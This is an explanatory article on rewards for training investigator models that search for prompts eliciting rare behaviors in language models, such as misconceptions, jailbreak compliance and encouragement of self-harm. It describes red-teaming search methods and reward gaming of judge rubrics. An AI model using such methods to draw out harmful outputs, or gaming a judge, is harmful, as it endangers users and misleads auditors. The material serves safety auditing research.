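# Token Log-Likelihood and Judge Verdicts as Rewards for Eliciting Language Model Behaviors

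## How a search for model behaviors is set up and rewarded

Behavior elicitation is the search for prompts that lead a language model to behave in a specified way. The behavior may be serious, such as complying with a request that the developer trained the model to refuse, or mild, such as repeating a popular misconception. Searching by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers now often use reinforcement learning to train a second language model to do it. The second model writes many prompts, each prompt receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes prompts like the high-scoring ones more likely. However, a high-scoring prompt may not elicit the behavior the auditor had in mind.

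Automation matters most when the behavior is rare. A developer may test a model on thousands of examples before release, but the released model will answer far more requests than that. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* calls this gap a major difficulty in designing safety tests. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalog from the research lab Transluce, lists more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some of these behaviors appeared in only 1% of responses, even to prompts that an automated search had already picked out as able to trigger them.

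A typical setup involves three models. The target model is the one under investigation. The investigator writes prompts for it. A judge, also a language model, reads the target's response and decides or scores whether the response shows the behavior, usually by checking it against a rubric, which is a description of the behavior in ordinary language. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, write the training goal as

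$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid r),\; y \sim p_M(\cdot \mid x)}\left[S_r(x,y)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the rubric, $\pi_\theta$ is the investigator with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $x$ is a prompt it writes, $p_M$ is the target, $y$ is the target's response, and $S_r(x,y)$ is the judge's score between 0 and 100. The goal is to find the investigator whose prompts get the highest average score. Training changes only $\theta$, so the target and the judge stay fixed.

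The investigator can be trained on many goals and then propose prompts for a new one without starting the search from scratch. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call this amortizing the search, because the compute-intensive trial and error happens once, during training. They restrict the task to a single prompt and response, and define two kinds of goal.

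### Exact strings and rubrics

In string elicitation, the investigator receives a response $y$ and must write a prompt $x$ after which the target produces exactly $y$. If $y$ is "over the lazy dog", then "The quick brown fox jumps" is a good prompt. The reward is computed without a judge. It is the string log-likelihood, $\log p_m(y \mid x)$, which is the logarithm of the probability that the target $p_m$ gives to $y$ after $x$.

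Rubric elicitation accepts any response that fits a description. For example, Li and colleagues tried to elicit the misconception that veins look blue because the blood in them has lost its oxygen. (Deoxygenated blood is dark red.) The judge receives the target's response and is asked whether it supports the pair "Why do veins appear blue?" and "Veins appear blue due to deoxygenated blood". The investigator tries to elicit a response for which the judge answers "Yes". Li and colleagues built 3,600 rubrics of this form from the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and another 3,804 from descriptions of aberrant behavior in a psychiatric manual.

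In the veins example, the target could express the misconception in countless ways, at any length. A good rubric would count them all, while a string goal covers only one wording. An auditor usually wants to raise the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a prompt makes the target show the behavior in any wording.

Li and colleagues add two terms to whichever reward they use. One favors variety among the investigator's prompts, since a search on reward alone can settle on a single trick. The other favors prompts that are probable under the target model, since the search can also produce gibberish.

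### What the target and the judge return

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the model draws the next token from those probabilities. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). It is zero for a token that is certain to be chosen and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely.

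The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each computed after the prompt and all the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_m(y \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{|y|} \log p_m(y_l \mid x, y_{<l}).$$

Suppose the desired string has three tokens, and after one prompt the target gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The string then has a probability of 0.01 and a log-likelihood of about −4.6. A slightly different prompt raises the last token's probability to 0.4, which raises the string's probability to 0.02 and its log-likelihood to about −3.9. If the auditor sampled one response after each prompt, both would almost certainly differ from the string, and the prompts would look equally bad even though the second has a higher log-likelihood. The auditor can compute the log-likelihood without sampling a response, by feeding the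 prompt and the desired string to the target together and reading off the probability of each token in the string.

The simplest judge output is a verdict, a binary or coarse decision on one response. In *WeirdChat*, the judge reaches its verdict through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Other judges return a number, like the 0-to-100 score of Burzyński and colleagues. For one of their tasks, Li and colleagues used the integer from 1 to 10 that the judge gave the highest log-probability, discarding the probabilities of the other nine.

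For rubric goals, the reward is the log-probability that the judge assigns to the desired answer, such as "Yes", given the rubric and the response. This makes the reward graded, even though the judge nominally answers yes or no. For example, the judge might answer "No" for two responses about veins but give "Yes" a probability of 0.02 for one and 0.10 for the other. Their rewards would then be about −3.9 and −2.3. This judge-token probability differs from the string log-likelihood, which is the target's log-probability of the response itself.

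### Density and accuracy

A reward is dense if it usually differs between two attempts, even when both fail, and sparse if nearly all attempts get the same reward until one succeeds. String log-likelihood is dense because two different prompts almost never give a long string exactly the same probability. A judge's verdict on a rare behavior is sparse. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, Schwettmann describes this sparsity as the obstacle the lab met when it trained investigators to find very rare behaviors.

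A reward can be sparse even when it is scored on a fine scale. The judge used by Burzyński and colleagues scores responses on a hundred-point scale, but its rubric gives no credit for a response that merely avoids refusing or discusses the subject in general terms. Nearly all of the investigator's early prompts end in a refusal and so score zero, and these scores don't show which prompts came closer to eliciting the behavior.

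Density is easy to get if nothing else matters: a random number generator supplies a perfectly dense reward. The other property a reward needs is accuracy, that is, whether it measures the behavior. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, pull the two apart formally. They studied reward models, which score a language model's outputs as a stand-in for some true reward. Their measure of accuracy is the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward does. Their measure of separation is the variance of the reward over the outputs that the learner currently produces, which equals half the average squared difference between two independent draws:

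$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r - r')^2\right].$$

Accuracy depends only on how a reward ranks outputs, while variance depends on how far apart it scores them, so a reward can have high accuracy and low variance, or the reverse. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward than from a very inaccurate one if the accurate reward gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the model is likely to produce. The proof assumes a simplified learner with a separate adjustable number for every possible output, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory.

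In their setting the learner writes responses, but an investigator writes prompts, so here the result applies to how much rewards vary across the prompts the investigator is likely to write at that point in training. The density of a reward therefore depends partly on the investigator. A judge may give the same verdict on every prompt from an untrained investigator, yet give informative verdicts once the investigator succeeds a third of the time.

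An accurate verdict on one response also reveals little about how often the prompt elicits the behavior. Suppose one prompt elicits the veins misconception once in a hundred responses and another once in ten thousand. Given one response to each prompt, a flawless judge will usually return "No" for both, correctly. Those two verdicts give almost no information about the hundredfold difference in elicitation probability.

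String log-likelihood can be a poor measure of a behavior because it covers only the tokens in the string. If the string is "Veins appear blue due to deoxygenated blood", a prompt that reliably produces the misconception in other words may get a very low reward, while a prompt that leads the target to state the sentence and then call it a myth could get a high one. Judges also make mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues report that their first judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation, and that automated search often exploits gaps of this kind in a rubric. Raising the reward without producing the intended behavior is called reward gaming. A dense reward does not prevent it and may make these gaps easier for the search to find.

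### How the reward changes the investigator

The two training methods that recur in this research both learn by comparing attempts at the same goal, so it is a serious problem when those attempts earn identical rewards.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it to train models on human preferences between two responses. Li and colleagues apply it to prompts. For a given string $y$ the investigator writes several candidate prompts, and the target's probability of $y$ ranks them. In each pair the higher-ranked prompt is the winner $x^w$ and the lower-ranked one the loser $x^l$. Training then maximizes the average of

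$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w \mid y)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l \mid y)}\right),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the investigator, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before the update, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ governs how closely the investigator must stay to the frozen copy. In plain terms, the update shifts probability from the loser to the winner, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the investigator currently has in the wrong order. Li and colleagues repeat the cycle with fresh prompts from the improved investigator.

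DPO in this form uses only the order of the rewards, so a pair with log-likelihoods of −4.6 and −3.9 counts the same as a pair with −40 and −4. Two prompts with equal rewards can't be ranked, so when every verdict is "No" there are no pairs to train on.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics, does use the size of the rewards. The learner makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt receives an advantage, its reward measured against the rest of the group:

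$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty keeps the learner close to a reference version of itself. Because the reward signal comes entirely from comparing attempts within a group, GRPO often uses many more samples per task than related methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per task.

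If four prompts get judge scores of 0, 0, 0 and 100, the average is 25 and the standard deviation is about 43, so the successful prompt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four score 0, every advantage is zero and the investigator learns nothing from the group. With log-likelihood rewards of −4.6, −3.9, −5.3 and −4.2, all four prompts have failed to produce the string, but their advantages are roughly −0.2, +1.1, −1.5 and +0.6, so the investigator can learn from each of them. Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback, because the advantages would be the same if the differences were a hundred times smaller. When small differences in a dense reward are only noise, GRPO trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences.

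### What access each signal requires

Neither method needs to alter the target or trace how its internal parameters affect the reward. Both need the reward itself, and the two signals require very different levels of access to the target. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, ranks access to a model's weights above access to its log-probabilities, since an auditor can always compute log-probabilities from the weights. It ranks both above black-box access, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs.

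Most commercial services are near the black-box end. Chauvin and colleagues requested log-probabilities through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned any. Those endpoints gave values for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a documented maximum of 20 for OpenAI's and Google's interfaces. Policies also differ between models from the same company. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message that rules out log-probabilities for reasoning models.

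Log-probabilities for twenty tokens per position are rarely enough to compute a string reward. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that vendors supply log-probabilities only along the sequence the model generated. When a behavior is rare, the target nearly always generates something other than the desired string, and after the two texts diverge, the service returns no log-probabilities for the rest of the string. An auditor could estimate the string's probability by sampling many responses and counting matches, but a one-in-a-million string would take about a million samples to appear once. A string log-likelihood reward therefore usually requires a target with open weights.

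A verdict requires only the text of a response, so it works with any target that answers prompts. It takes more computation per attempt, because the target must write out a response and the judge must read it. The auditor can run the judge locally, with access to all its log-probabilities, and so can get a judge-token probability even when the target is closed and returns only text.

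## What each signal tells the learner, in theory

### The log-likelihood of a long string

The string log-likelihood adds up one term per token, so an investigator can learn from it long before the target has any real chance of producing the string. Take a string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 after some prompt. The whole string has a probability of $10^{-20}$. An auditor who sampled a million responses per second would wait about three million years, on average, to see it once. Its log-likelihood, however, is a manageable number:

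$$\log p_m(y \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{20} \log 0.1 = 20 \times (-2.303) \approx -46.05.$$

If changing the prompt doubles the probability of one token and leaves the others unchanged, the string's log-likelihood rises by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. This gain doesn't depend on the string's length, the token's position, or the probabilities of the other tokens.

This depends on the logarithm. If the auditor used the string's probability as the reward, the second prompt would gain only $10^{-20}$. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rewards in a related setting. The learner writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reward is the probability, or the log-probability, of a reference answer given that reasoning. The reasoning corresponds to the prompt in elicitation. On average, the probability reward equals a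 binary reward for an answer that exactly matches the reference.

The choice of reward hardly mattered for short mathematical answers. With the most likely next token always chosen, a small Llama model's success rate on the MATH benchmark rose from 17% to 43% with binary rewards, 43% with log-probability rewards and 44% with probability rewards. On long proofs, probability rewards left the same model's perplexity unchanged at 3.62, while log-probability rewards lowered it to 3.04. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the reference text better.

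The probability reward should also fail for investigators, since long strings have tiny probabilities there too. The log-probability reward's success is weaker evidence about investigators, because training in that experiment also changed the model that assigns the probabilities. The written reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, so the method had become ordinary training on the reference proofs. An investigator can't improve its reward that way, because the target model stays fixed.

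The logarithm also has a drawback once success is within reach. It gives equal rewards for equal ratios, so a rise from $10^{-20}$ to $2 \times 10^{-20}$ earns as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. An investigator that trains on many strings at once may therefore gain as much reward from improving hopeless strings as from improving nearly reliable ones. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw a related effect on MATH. When the Llama model sampled its answers from its own probabilities, it was right 35% of the time after log-probability training and 41% after binary training. They suggest that log-probability training smooths out a model's predictions because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

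### Verdicts on a rare behavior

In each attempt, the investigator writes a new prompt, the target responds once, and the judge reads the response. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of 128 succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{128}$.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of any success in 128 attempts | Average attempts until the first success |
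|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 12% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.3% | 10,000 |

When successes do occur, they move the investigator in the right direction on average. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) shows that for a single task with binary rewards, the expected GRPO update is a positive multiple of the gradient of the success rate. The paper studies models that solve mathematics problems, but the same algebra applies to an investigator that writes prompts for one rubric. If the judge is accurate, this success rate is what the auditor wants to increase.

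The problem is that individual updates vary widely around that average. With 128 attempts per group and $p = 0.0001$, Kim and Barke calculate that about 98.7% of groups produce no update, and that the variance of the update is at least 77.6 times the squared size of its mean.

In one such group, with one success and 127 failures, the successful prompt gets an advantage of about +11.3 and each of the others gets about −0.09, so the update strongly favors a single prompt. That prompt may have a high elicitation probability, since such prompts produce more than their share of successes. It may also be one of many equally poor prompts and have succeeded by chance, and one verdict isn't enough to tell which.

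### How training stalls

To form its update, GRPO multiplies each attempt's advantage by the direction in parameter space that makes that prompt more likely, and averages the results:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid r).$$

When all rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero, so $\hat g = 0$ whatever the prompts were. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations either set the advantages to zero directly or add a small constant to the denominator.) The investigator therefore learns nothing from a group of 128 successes or a group of 128 failures.

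*ExTra* (2026) gives this result as a lemma but notes that if training includes the penalty that ties the learner to its reference version, the gradient of that penalty remains. A stalled investigator may therefore drift back toward its starting point. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that loss curves and accuracy look stable while the updates have stopped working, so the stall is also easy to overlook.

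One common remedy is to discard uninformative groups. *DAPO* (2025), a training system built on GRPO, drops tasks on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This keeps the batch useful when some tasks are easier than others, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that DAPO nearly always discards the hardest tasks. An auditor looking for one rare behavior has no easier tasks to train on instead. The auditor could keep sampling until the group contained both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts this takes as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which is about 10 at $p = 0.1$ and 10,000 at $p = 0.0001$.

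*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) mentions another option, which is to score each attempt against a fixed constant instead of the group's average. A group of failures then produces an update, but all 128 prompts get the same negative score. The update moves the investigator away from what it has tried without showing which attempt came closest.

DPO also stalls when passing responses are rare, because it can't use tied pairs. If each response passes with probability $p$, the two binary verdicts in a pair differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. About 2% of pairs are usable at $p = 0.01$, and only one in 5,000 at $p = 0.0001$.

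An auditor might try to rescue the tied pairs by picking winners at random. Let $d$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO objective, which measures how far the investigator has shifted its preference between two prompts since the frozen copy. If a pair appears equally often with each prompt as the winner, its contribution is proportional to

$$\log \sigma(d) + \log \sigma(-d),$$

which is largest at $d = 0$. The best the investigator can do on such a pair is to leave its preference where it was.

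Experiments on near-ties support this. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained translation and summarization models on clear preferences, with and without pairs of nearly equal quality. Adding the near-ties made the models worse at the task and kept them closer to the reference model. Two modified versions of DPO that represent ties explicitly avoided the loss in performance. But they also push $d$ toward zero on a tie, so they wouldn't help an investigator whose attempts all fail.

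More sampling makes ties less common, but a rare behavior slows training even with unlimited samples. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount, and the bound holds even for a learner with exact gradients. The bound is proportional to $\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$, so a hundredfold drop in reward variance raises it about 4.6 times. For binary verdicts, the variance across prompts can't exceed $p(1-p)$, which is small when the behavior is rare.

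### Order and size

A graded score breaks these ties, but DPO and GRPO benefit from it differently. Because DPO uses only the order of the rewards, it learns exactly the same thing from a string's probability as from its log-likelihood. GRPO also uses their size, so the choice matters, as four prompts for the same string show:

| Probability of the string | Advantage if the reward is the probability | Advantage if the reward is the log-likelihood |
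|---|---|---|
| $10^{-20}$ | −0.58 | −0.80 |
| $2 \times 10^{-20}$ | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| $10^{-18}$ | −0.58 | −0.18 |
| $10^{-12}$ | +1.73 | +1.68 |

With probabilities as rewards, the first three prompts look identical, as if the judge had returned one "Yes" and three "No"s. In practice, even the +1.73 advantage would shrink to almost zero, because the constant that implementations add to the standard deviation (often around $10^{-6}$) is far larger than any of these probabilities. With log-likelihoods, GRPO also separates the three weaker prompts from one another.

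DPO can still make some use of reward size if the auditor chooses pairs based on it. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that pairs with small reward gaps trained models poorly, while pairs with a winner about two standard deviations above the mean and a loser about two below usually did best. The objective can also be modified to include the gap. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) subtract a multiple of the rating gap inside $\sigma$. They prove that, with accurate ratings, this removes the exponential dependence on reward range found in known guarantees for methods that learn from rankings alone. The advantage remains when the ratings contain some error. These results concern responses rated by people or reward models, but the reasoning suggests that an investigator trained with plain DPO wastes much of the information in a graded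 score.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that GRPO biases training when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, because this changes how much each task counts. In Kim and Barke's worked example with groups of 16, GRPO multiplies the true gradient by about 3.16 for a task with a 5% success rate and by 1.87 for one with a 50% success rate. An investigator trained this way on many rubrics therefore doesn't simply maximize its average success rate. The extra weight favors rarer behaviors, which may suit an auditor, but it can't help with behaviors so rare that the rewards within every group are equal.

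### One wording out of many

So far the comparison favors log-likelihood, which almost never ties. Its weakness is that it covers only one wording, while the elicitation probability covers them all. In the definition that Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic use, $B(y) = 1$ when response $y$ shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, and the elicitation probability of a prompt $x$ is

$$P_B(x) = \sum_{y} p_m(y \mid x)\,B(y).$$

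A fixed string $y^*$ that shows the behavior contributes one term to this sum, so its probability is a lower bound on the elicitation probability. This bound can be very loose.

Suppose prompt A gives the string a probability of 0.01 and the behavior a probability of 0.02. Prompt B gives the string 0.001 and the behavior 0.6. B elicits the behavior 30 times as often, but the log-likelihoods are −4.6 for A and −6.9 for B, so both DPO and GRPO would favor A. Splitting the reward into two parts shows why:

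$$\log p_m(y^* \mid x) = \log P_B(x) + \log \frac{p_m(y^* \mid x)}{P_B(x)}.$$

The first part is the logarithm of the elicitation probability. The second depends on the string's share of all the responses that show the behavior, which is 1/2 for A and 1/600 for B. An investigator can raise its reward by making the behavior more common or by finding prompts that lead the target to use the auditor's exact words when it shows the behavior.

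Verdicts are a much better way to compare the same two prompts. If the judge reads one response to each, B succeeds alone 59% of the time, A succeeds alone less than 1% of the time, and the remaining 40% are ties. If we divide all four probabilities by 1,000, the verdicts tie 99.9% of the time, while the log-likelihood is still higher for A by the same margin. So as the behavior gets rarer, the verdicts provide less and less information about which prompt is better, while the log-likelihood still ranks the wrong one higher, with no sign of the error.

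How often this happens depends on the behavior. If the target can express it in only a few ways, the string's share stays fairly constant across prompts, and log-likelihood is a good guide. For a misconception that the target might state in a sentence or develop over a page, the share can vary by many orders of magnitude.

### Length and averaging

Longer strings make the problem worse, because more of the reward comes from tokens unrelated to the behavior. In a 200-token response, for example, five tokens might carry the misconception about veins. A prompt that makes each of the other 195 tokens 2% more likely, in relative terms, raises the log-likelihood by 3.9. A prompt that makes one of the five key tokens ten times as likely raises it by only 2.3. The first prompt gets the higher reward because it better matches the style of the response.

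Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens does not fix this. All the prompts in a group have the same target string, so the division shrinks every reward by the same factor. DPO uses only the order of the rewards, which stays the same, and GRPO's normalization cancels the factor. The division matters for methods that don't rescale rewards within a group, because without it long strings count for more than short ones. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used such a method and still found little difference. On proofs, the Llama model reached a perplexity of 3.04 with the summed log-likelihood and 3.06 with the per-token average.

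Averaging over tokens also makes it harder to see how likely the whole string is. A mean log-probability of −0.1 per token corresponds to a probability of 0.37 for a 10-token string but about two in a billion for a 200-token string.

*RLPR* (2025) changes the reward more deeply by replacing the length-normalized product of the token probabilities with their ordinary mean. It describes the product as noisy and too sensitive to small variations such as synonyms. For example, nine tokens of a ten-token answer might each have a probability of 0.9, while the tenth has 0.0001 because the target uses an unlikely synonym. The normalized product is then 0.36, while the mean is 0.81, close to the 0.9 it would be if the tenth token were as likely as the others.

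This tolerance is useful if the unlikely token only affects the wording. If the behavior depends on that token, the mean gives a high reward to a prompt that almost never elicits the behavior. The mean also barely rewards early progress on that token. A rise in its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to the log-likelihood but only 0.001 to the mean.

### Measuring the elicitation probability

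The direct way to measure an elicitation probability is to sample many responses to one prompt and compute the fraction that show the behavior. With $k$ responses, the standard error is $\sqrt{P_B(1-P_B)/k}$. Measuring a probability of 0.0001 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million responses to that prompt. An investigator in training tries thousands of prompts, so this method requires far too many samples to use as a reward.

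Jones and colleagues at Anthropic therefore used substitutes that take less compute to study requests that a model should refuse. The first was the probability of a specific output, which takes a single pass through the model but, they note, misses correct answers that put the same words in another order. The second was the probability of an informative keyword, given the words before it in that output. This probability is larger and takes as little compute, but using it assumes that a user can write the start of the model's response. The third was the share of sampled responses that contain the keyword anywhere, which is closer to the real goal but takes much more compute.

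They used these measurements from a small set of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set. The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Among the most effective prompts, the score grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. For specific outputs, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

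They then repeated the exercise with sampled responses, drawing at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. The pattern in the most effective prompts therefore seems to extend beyond fixed strings, although the sampled data were noisier.

This is good evidence that a string's probability can help measure risk, but weaker evidence that it makes a good reward. The prompts in these experiments came from a model that was not trained to raise the probability of the chosen output. An investigator is trained to do that, and it will find prompts like A, for which the string is likely but the behavior is not.

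Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed to measure the behavior itself. The auditor draws responses from a source that shows the behavior more often than the target does, then weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the source. The weighted average still estimates the target's own elicitation probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds such sources by steering the target's internal activations toward unsafe outputs, and finds that the advantage over plain sampling grows as the behavior gets rarer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports that an earlier method of this kind needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs with a probability near 0.0001. It also warns that some of these methods need examples of the behavior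 to build the source, and these can be hard to find when the behavior is rare. Transluce's propensity bound (PRBO) combines a steered source of responses, a judge's score and the target's log-probabilities in the investigator's reward.

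## A bound that joins judge scores to log-probabilities

In 2025, Transluce was training investigators to find prompts that lead a model to encourage the user to self-harm. The behavior was so rare that the judge's verdicts were too sparse a reward. Schwettmann explains that the lab got a smoother reward by sampling responses from a separate proposal model. Transluce introduced this reward, the propensity bound, in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. The targets included Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the search found models encouraging self-harm after ordinary-seeming prompts, according to *3b1b Talent*, a 3Blue1Brown recruitment page that summarizes the work.

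The investigator writes a prompt $x$ as before, but the response $y$ now comes from a proposal distribution $q$, usually a modified version of the target that shows the behavior more often. The judge scores the response. The auditor then computes how likely that same text is under the target $p$ and under the proposal. In the notation of Burzyński and colleagues, the reward is

$$\hat R(x,y) = \lambda S(x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim q(\cdot \mid x),$$

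where $S$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ is its weight. If the proposal is ten times as likely as the target to write the response, the last two terms subtract $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The reward can therefore rise as the target becomes more likely to write a successful response, long before it has actually written one.

### What the reward bounds

The average of this reward over the proposal's responses is a lower bound on

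$$V(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\right].$$

This quantity is easiest to interpret when a perfect response scores 0 and all others score less. Burzyński and colleagues shift their judge's scale from 0–100 to −100–0, for this or a similar reason, and use $\lambda = 1.1$. A perfect response then contributes 1 to the average inside the logarithm, and a response that scores −10 contributes $e^{-11}$, or about 0.00002. If every imperfect response contributed exactly zero, $V(x)$ would be the logarithm of the elicitation probability.

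However, partial successes also raise $V$. A target that always falls one point short gets $V = -1.1$, the same as a target that succeeds perfectly a third of the time and otherwise fails completely. So $V$ combines how often the target shows the behavior with how fully it shows it, and can be high even if the target never succeeds perfectly.

The derivation takes two steps. The first rewrites the average over the target's responses as an average over the proposal's, by multiplying and dividing by $q$:

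$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{\lambda S}\right] = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,e^{\lambda S(x,y)} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p}{q}\,e^{\lambda S}\right].$$

(If the proposal can't write some responses that the target can, the right side is smaller, and the lower bound still holds.) The second step is Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downward, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

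$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{\lambda S}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\lambda S + \log p - \log q\right].$$

The bound reduces to each of the simple rewards for a particular choice of proposal, and a useful proposal lies somewhere between those two choices. If the proposal always produces the same response $y^*$, then $\log q = 0$ and the bound becomes $\lambda S(x,y^*) + \log p(y^* \mid x)$. This is the string log-likelihood plus a constant if the judge's score for $y^*$ doesn't depend on the prompt. If the proposal is the target itself, the two log-probabilities cancel, which leaves $\lambda$ times the target's average judge score, and the reward is as sparse as before.

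### How tight the bound is

Take a behavior that the target can show in only two ways, with probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002 after some prompt. Both responses score 0, and all others score so low that they contribute nothing. The true value is $\log 0.0008 = -7.13$. The bound depends on how the proposal divides its responses between the two:

| Proposal | Bound | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Always the rarer response | −8.52 | 1.39 |
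| Always the commoner response | −7.42 | 0.29 |
| Half and half | −7.27 | 0.14 |
| 75% commoner, 25% rarer | −7.13 | 0 |

The 75/25 proposal is exact because it matches the target's own proportions: the commoner response is three times as likely as the rarer one under both. In general, the best proposal is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,e^{\lambda S(x,y)}}{e^{V(x)}},$$

and the bound falls short of $V$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*)$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a proposal that writes one fixed response, and a score that counts only full successes, this shortfall is the negative logarithm of the string's share of the successful responses. That share is what made string log-likelihood rank prompts wrongly. A broader proposal reduces the error, but the investigator can still gain reward by making the target's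 successes look more like the proposal's, without making them more common.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) studies the usual objective in reinforcement learning for language models, which rewards a model for high-scoring responses and penalizes it for moving away from its starting point. Dividing that objective by the weight on the penalty gives the right side of the inequality above, with the trained model as $q$ and the original model as $p$. Training adjusts $q$ and keeps $p$ fixed, while an investigator adjusts the prompt. The paper also shows that without the penalty, the best model writes only the highest-scoring response. An auditor who trains a proposal on judge scores alone may therefore end up with a single response, which turns the bound back into a string reward.

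The inequality holds for the average reward but not for every draw. With the half-and-half proposal, the reward is −6.73 when the proposal generates the more common response, which is above the true value of −7.13, and −7.82 when it generates the rarer one. This difference is noise, since the prompt is the same both times. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that the noise disappears when the proposal is exact. In the example, the 75/25 proposal is exact, so it gives −7.13 whichever response it generates.

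They also describe a way to check how loose a bound is. If the auditor has samples from $q^*$, averaging the same reward over them gives an upper bound on $V$. For the half-and-half proposal the upper bound is −7.00, so $V$ lies between −7.27 and −7.00. These samples are hard to get. In this example the auditor could sample the target until it showed the behavior, but each sample from $q^*$ would take 1,250 attempts on average.

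### Building a proposal

A good proposal shows the behavior often and in the ways the target would, but these aims conflict. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, stronger steering of the target's activations makes harmful responses more frequent but can make them less like the target's own, so the method searches for the setting that gives the most accurate estimates. The original propensity-bound work on red-teaming instead prefilled the start of the target's reasoning, and Burzyński and colleagues used a copy of the target that they had trained to refuse less often.

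*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* trains a proposal without examples of the behavior. It uses a graded score to update the weights of a copy of the target, and strengthens a penalty on divergence from the original when the importance weights become unstable. The penalty matters because mismatches accumulate over long responses. If the target gives each token half the probability that the proposal does, a 200-token response has a correction of $200 \times \log 0.5$, or about −139.

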